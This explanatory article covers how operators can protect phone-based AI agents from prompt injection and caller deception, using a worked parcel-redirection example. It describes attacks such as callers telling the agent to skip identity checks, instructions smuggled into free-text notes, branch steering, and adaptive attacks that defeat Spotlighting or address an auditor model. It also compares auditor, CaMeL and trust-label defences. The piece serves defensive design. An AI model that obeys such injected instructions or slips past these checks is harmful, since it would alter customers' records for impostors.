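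A detector's alerts can also be much less reliable in practice than in tests. In the first test of the attention detector, 98% of alerts were correct, but that figure depends on what share of the test samples were attacks. If only one call in a thousand is an attack, a much larger share of the detector's alerts will be wrong.

It also matters whether the false alarm rate applies to a call or to a clip. Emvo's classifier processes at most 30 seconds at a time, so a longer call contains several clips, each of which could cause a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of clips, and their errors are independent, the chance that it flags an honest call with ten clips is

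$$1-0.99^{10}\approx 0.096$$

or nearly 10%. The operator would then get about 9,550 false alerts instead of 999.

If an employee needs three minutes to check each alert, the original 1,095 alerts take about 55 hours. The operator may have enough staff time for this, but an employee who finds that ten out of eleven alerts are false may start to dismiss them without listening properly. The operator could have the detector block every flagged call, but then 999 honest callers couldn't finish their calls.

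The operator can reduce false alerts by checking only calls in which the agent tried to make a sensitive change. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 calls include a change of contact details, and all 100 attacks are among them. With the same detector, false alerts fall from 999 to 49, and about two thirds of the alerts are real. But this approach would miss attacks on other fields, such as free-text notes.

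All these calculations assume that the detector can recognise every kind of attack in the sample. If half of the 100 attacks are plain lies that it can't tell from honest statements, it will catch about 48 attacks instead of 96 and raise just as many false alerts.

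## Which system designs limit the damage?

If an attack gets past the agent and its filters, the operator can still limit what it changes. The most reliable limits are in ordinary software outside the language model, where nothing a caller says can rewrite them. These limits can confine an agent to one customer's record, stop it from skipping an identity check, and keep a new value out of use until somebody confirms it, but they can't establish that the value is true.

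In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger an action with harmful side effects. On a phone call, the first "hello" is untrusted input, so an agent that followed this principle strictly could never save anything. A phone agent needs a weaker version, in which the call recipient can trigger a few narrow changes and the operator's software decides which. The measurements described here come from agents that read text or computer screens, and none involved speech, so they don't show how well any of these designs works on a call.

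### Why a rule in the system prompt isn't enough

An operator can quickly add "only change the address of the customer you called" to the system prompt. This helps with honest callers, but it is the weakest layer of protection because what a caller says can affect whether the model follows the instruction. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) similarly argues that mandatory privacy checks belong in code because attackers manipulate how the agent interprets its prompt.

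Ying and colleagues tested two defences that only add wording to the prompt. On GPT-4o, direct injection still succeeded in 54% to 94% of cases, compared with 83% to 97% without a defence. On GLM-4.7, one of the defences let through between 0% and 90% of attacks, depending on how the attacker presented the instruction. The injected tasks were language exercises, not changes to records, but Dong and colleagues found a similar weakness in a stricter written policy, which still failed in 8 of 18 sessions.

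Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, did much better on GPT-4o, where at most 7% of attacks succeeded. It also blocked most attacks on GLM-4.7, but the agent then completed only 6% to 41% of users' own tasks. Nasr and colleagues got past Spotlighting more than 95% of the time when their attack could adapt.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that a booking assistant with free access to a calendar and only a system prompt to restrain it is "vulnerable to all kinds of prompt injections". This is an expert judgement rather than a test result, but it fits the measurements.

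### One change of address, step by step

Suppose the parcel company's agent phones Ruth Dale about tomorrow's delivery to 12 Station Road. Ruth might answer and say she has moved to 40 Mill Lane. Her flatmate Tom might answer instead, pretend to be her and give a friend's address, 9 Quay Street. Or the number might now belong to a stranger, who orders the agent to skip the identity check and redirect somebody else's parcel.

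The table shows what each control could do about this. The entries follow from how the controls work, and aren't measured rates.

| Control | What it stops | What it lets through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission for one record | Changes to other customers' records | False values in the right record | Refuses people who manage two accounts |
| Fixed field formats | Instructions and nonsense in structured fields | False values in the right format | Refuses some unusual but real addresses |
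| Server-side checks | Skipped identity checks and invented approvals | Lies by someone who passes the check | Development work and a short delay |
| Separate free text | Notes that steer a later model | Notes that mislead a human reader | Agents can't act on useful notes |
| Read-back | Most mishearing | Lies | Several seconds for each change |
| Holding area | Immediate use of a false value | Anything that nobody checks before release | Hours or days of delay |
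| Second-channel confirmation | Lies by someone who controls only the phone | Lies by someone who controls both channels | Refuses people who have lost the old channel |
| Human review | Orders to the agent and odd patterns | Plausible lies | Staff time |
| Source labels | A claim that later passes for a verified fact | The false claim itself | Changes to every program that reads the record |

The first control is a permission that the company's server can issue before the phone rings, since the parcel has already been identified. It allows one address change on that shipment and expires when the call ends. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend something similar for a shop's chatbot, which should have no access to other customers' data during a session. The permission should cover only this parcel, because a false address saved to Ruth's account would affect every later delivery.

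The model can use this permission without receiving the shipment number. ElevenLabs' *dynamic variables* describes secret variables for private identifiers, which the platform puts in request headers and never sends to a model provider. If a tool accepts a shipment number from the model, the server has to compare it with the permission and reject the request if they don't match.

The person who answers then gives a postcode. Ordinary code compares it with the one on file and saves the result. When a change arrives, the server looks up this saved result and ignores any model output indicating that the caller has passed. In *From Recon to Free Flights*, Amit (2026) writes that, in general, every back-end tool must validate its inputs independently and not trust the agent. The article comes from the security vendor Akamai and concerns a fictional travel agent, so it illustrates the principle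 without showing how often such attacks succeed.

The stranger fails here because he doesn't know the postcode, but Tom passes because he lives with Ruth. In Aegis, too, query-only database access stopped attacks on the identity check but did not stop false data.

The company also has to decide how much the server reveals when it refuses a request. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, the content checker returns only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED", so that an explanation can't leak anything about protected records. If a phone agent's refusals were just as short, the stranger would learn less about what to fake next, but an honest caller wouldn't know what went wrong.

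The address goes into separate fields for house number, street and postcode, and the server checks it against a list of real addresses. This catches an instruction given as a street name, but it accepts 9 Quay Street because that address exists. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system that also checks, for each field, whether the value's source has the authority to set it. A value from an untrusted source can enter a particular field after trusted code has validated it, but that approval doesn't extend to any other field.

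Tom might add that the driver should leave the parcel behind the blue bin. A rigid format has no field for that request, so it goes into a note. Santos-Grueiro proposes copying such text as inert data, labeled with its origin, and treating it as untrusted again whenever another agent reads it. The simplest way to do this is to show the note to the driver and keep it out of every agent's input. The drawback is that the agent that answers Ruth's call tomorrow won't know about the bin.

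All of these checks also have to apply to any address that a second model extracts from the transcript after the call.

### Reading the change back

The agent now reads the new address aloud and asks whether it is right. Ruth can correct it if speech recognition heard "Hill Lane", but Tom will say yes if 9 Quay Street is the address he gave.

How much this helps depends on how many wrong entries are mistakes. Suppose, as in an earlier illustration, that 3% of saved values are wrong through mishearing and 0.1% through tampering, and that people catch nine mishearings in ten. The share of wrong entries falls from 3.1% to

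$$0.1\times 3\% + 0.1\% = 0.4\%$$

That improvement is large enough that it would justify read-back even if nobody ever attacked the agent. But read-back removes none of the tampering, which now accounts for a quarter of the wrong entries instead of about 3%. Staff at a company with good read-back therefore have more reason to suspect tampering when they find a wrong address.

Read-back can also expose a command that a third party plays into the call, but only if the spoken address is the one the server is about to save. Otherwise, a manipulated model could read out one address and submit another. The server can prevent this by writing the sentence itself from the pending change and sending it directly to speech synthesis. It can also ask for a key press instead of a spoken yes, so that no model has to interpret the answer.

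Even an attentive listener can miss a detail. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, discussing an email assistant, note that people may find it much harder to review an action by voice than on a screen. A listener can check something as short as a house number by ear, but not a long delivery note.

### Waiting, asking elsewhere and asking staff

The server can save 9 Quay Street as a proposed change and keep 12 Station Road as the current address. Someone still has to detect a false change, but the delay gives them time to do so, and the change is easy to discard because the old address is still stored. A clinic can hold a new phone number for two days without much harm, but the parcel company has only until the van leaves in the morning.

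Meanwhile the company emails Ruth at the address it already has and asks her to confirm. It must not use contact details that came from the same call, or Tom could confirm the false change himself. If Tom doesn't have access to her email, this is the first control that can stop him.

Deciding what to do if Ruth doesn't answer is difficult. If silence counts as approval, Tom succeeds whenever she doesn't check her email that evening. If the parcel goes to Station Road by default, an honest customer who has moved loses it. Keeping the parcel at the depot is safer, but it delays delivery and requires storage. Customers who have lost access to their old email are among the most likely to need their details changed, and they will need another way to prove who they are.

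The company could also stop taking addresses by phone. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a chatbot that chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as directing customers to the settings page where they can change their payment details themselves. The parcel agent could send Ruth a link to her account, where she would log in and type the address. Tom would then need her password. Customers who can't use the website would need an employee's help, and the company would lose much of what it wanted from a phone agent.

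An employee can also listen to the recording before the change takes effect. This would probably catch an order to skip the identity check. It would help much less against Tom, because the employee has never heard Ruth's voice and his request sounds ordinary. It also takes a lot of staff time. If 5,000 of every 100,000 calls change contact details and each review takes three minutes, the reviews take 250 hours. Reviewing only the most valuable 5% of parcels would cut this to 12.5 hours but leave the other 95% unreviewed.

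Frequent requests for approval can also wear people down. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) propose three tiers: read-only actions on open data need only a basic check, changes within the user's own environment may need a light confirmation, and irreversible or externally visible actions need approval through more than one factor. Redirecting a parcel would fall in the middle tier before the van leaves and in the highest tier afterwards. The paper is an engineering proposal from a security company, and Tallam and Miller didn't measure how well the tiers work.

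### AgentVisor audits each tool call

AgentVisor, built by Ying and colleagues, puts a second language model, the auditor, between the agent and its tools. The agent proposes a tool call, and the auditor decides whether to allow it. The auditor receives the system prompt, the user's request and a cleaned-up history of earlier actions. It doesn't receive the raw emails, web pages or other outside content that the agent has read, so an instruction hidden there can't reach it directly.

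The auditor applies three checks in order:

1. Suitability: does the system prompt allow this assistant to use this tool?
2. Taint: does the purpose of the call match what the user asked for, or a legitimate step towards it?
3. Integrity: do the values in the call match the people, places and limits that the user named?

If a check fails, the auditor returns a structured explanation of the violated rule, the constraints and the goal the agent may still pursue. The agent revises its call once, and the revised call runs without another audit.

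With GPT-4o as the agent and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the auditor, no direct injections succeeded, and no indirect method succeeded more than 1.7% of the time. Against undefended agents, direct injections succeeded up to 97% of the time and indirect ones up to 45%. When there was no attack, the defended agents completed 91% of tasks in the direct setting, down from 94% without the defense, and 85% in the indirect setting, the same as without it.

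Ying and colleagues also removed each part in turn. Without the suitability check, 39% of direct injections succeeded. Indirect injections succeeded 13% of the time without the taint check and about 9% of the time without the integrity check. When the auditor blocked bad calls and gave the agent no chance to correct them, agents under direct attack completed none of the users' own tasks. They completed 86% when they could correct the calls.

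The audit lengthened a simple harmless task from 2.1 to 3.0 seconds, and an attacked task took 5.1 seconds. On a phone call, the delay on a harmless task would add almost a second of silence, which most people would tolerate before a change to their records but not before every reply.

These results are strong, but Ying and colleagues tested only attacks written by people. Some told the auditor to ignore its security check, and none of those succeeded. The tests did not include attacks optimised by automated search, which Nasr and colleagues used to break most of the defences they tried. The auditor is still a language model, so its protection is probabilistic, unlike the server's permission for one shipment.

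AgentVisor also relies on the user's request to decide what the agent should do. In Ruth's case, the "user" is whoever answers her phone. When Tom asks for delivery to 9 Quay Street, all three checks pass because the agent is allowed to change addresses, the change matches his request, and the address in the tool call is the one he gave. If a television in the room gave the order and the transcript didn't separate the voices, the auditor might treat that as the user's request too. Ying and colleagues name audio attacks as future work.

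### CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, doesn't depend on a model to recognise bad behaviour. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains how it developed from his earlier idea of using two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but untrusted content goes only to a quarantined model that has no tools.

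Suppose a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder. The privileged model writes a short program that fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract an address, and sends the reminder there. It writes the program without seeing the email, so nothing in the email can add a step.

But an attacker who controls the email can still get the quarantined model to return the wrong address. The program then runs as written and sends the message to the attacker. This was the flaw in Willison's original design. CaMeL addresses it by running the program in a special interpreter, which tags every value with its source and who may see it. Because the address came from an email, it is tagged as untrusted, and a policy on the sending tool can block the message or require the user's approval.

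CaMeL's protection depends on its policies. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) points out that without them, CaMeL still separates the two models but does not check the flow of data. Someone has to write and maintain a policy for each tool, and Willison worries that users who face constant approval requests will start approving everything.

CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, as Tallam and Miller note. That assumption fails on an inbound line, where the caller is the user and may also be the attacker. An outbound call offers a way around this, because the operator knows the purpose of the call before anybody answers. The parcel company could supply the trusted request itself, and have the program ready before it dials:

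```
claim = extract_address(speech)
if postcode_matches(speech, file):
    propose_change(shipment, claim)
```

A model without access to tools would hold the conversation and extract the address. The stranger could tell it to redirect another parcel, but the program contains no such step. This design would also avoid part of the delay of using two models, since the planning happens before the call. It is an adaptation of the idea, and no one appears to have tested it on phone calls.

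The plan has to anticipate what people might say. If Ruth asks to combine two parcels and the program has no branch for that, she gets a refusal or waits for an employee. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their plans needed about 41 tool calls on average, versus about 5 in an ordinary text benchmark, and roughly half of each plan was fallbacks that never ran. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

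Foerster and colleagues also describe an attack they call branch steering, in which the attacker can't add a step but deceives the agent about which existing branch to take. For example, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice can lead the agent to click through to a malicious site. A caller could attempt the same thing if a language model decided whether the postcode matched, so `postcode_matches` in the program above should be an ordinary comparison of characters.

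Tom needs no such trick. His postcode is correct, and `claim` contains 9 Quay Street.

### Labels that stay with the value

CaMeL's tags would at least mark that address as something a caller said. The mark is most useful if it stays with the address after the call. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) extends the approach to agents that save data for later. In the paper's example, on Monday an agent stores an invoice containing an attacker's bank account, and on Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay it. The proposed system stores each result with a trust label and shows later planners only a description of the result. If a phone agent's notes worked this way, an instruction dictated on Monday wouldn't reach the model that plans Tuesday's actions.

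Before running a plan, SPA checks that no untrusted value feeds an action that requires a trusted one. In simplified form, a value $v$ that depends on inputs $x_1,\ldots,x_k$ is only as trustworthy as the worst of them:

$$I(v)=\min\big(I(x_1),\ldots,I(x_k)\big)$$

The action may run only if $I(v)$ reaches the level that it requires.

Girrens and Wang tested this on 97 tasks and 949 attack runs. With planning in advance but without the label rule, 0.4% of attacks succeeded. Adding the rule reduced this to zero, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. When tasks continued over several requests, the rule reduced attack success from 0.3% to 0.2% and task completion from 62.5% to 35.3%. The rule may be more useful than these small reductions in attack success suggest, because the attack, as the researchers acknowledge, only weakly tests delayed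 poisoning of stored data.

The agent completed fewer tasks because legitimate tasks also depend on outside information. A phone agent is an extreme case. If caller speech has a trust level of 0 and a delivery address requires 1, the rule blocks every change of address, including Ruth's.

Checking each argument separately solves part of this problem. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes a system that lets a web page supply the body of an email but not its recipient. The parcel company could likewise let a caller dictate a note but not choose the shipment number. But a delivery address is itself the target of an action, and only the caller can supply it.

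Labels can also spread too far. If a model reads both the call and Ruth's file before writing a summary, a cautious system marks the whole summary as untrusted, including facts that came only from the file. *Sightline* (2026) calls this label creep and tries to remove labels that came from inputs that didn't affect the result. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) traces part of the difficulty to the way the model processes its input, as a single stream that may mix several sources. The company can avoid much of this by having code rather than a model record the source of each field when saving it.

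Girrens and Wang suggest raising a value's trust level only after an explicit check. For the parcel company, that check could be Ruth's reply to the email. Until she replied, the record would list 9 Quay Street as a claim by a person who answered and knew the postcode. The route planner would ignore the address, and an employee who opened the file would see how weak the evidence for it was. Once she replied, the label would change to "confirmed by email".

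The label would still show only which checks the address had passed. If Tom can open Ruth's email, he can confirm the Quay Street address himself, and the false address will then have a stronger label than before.
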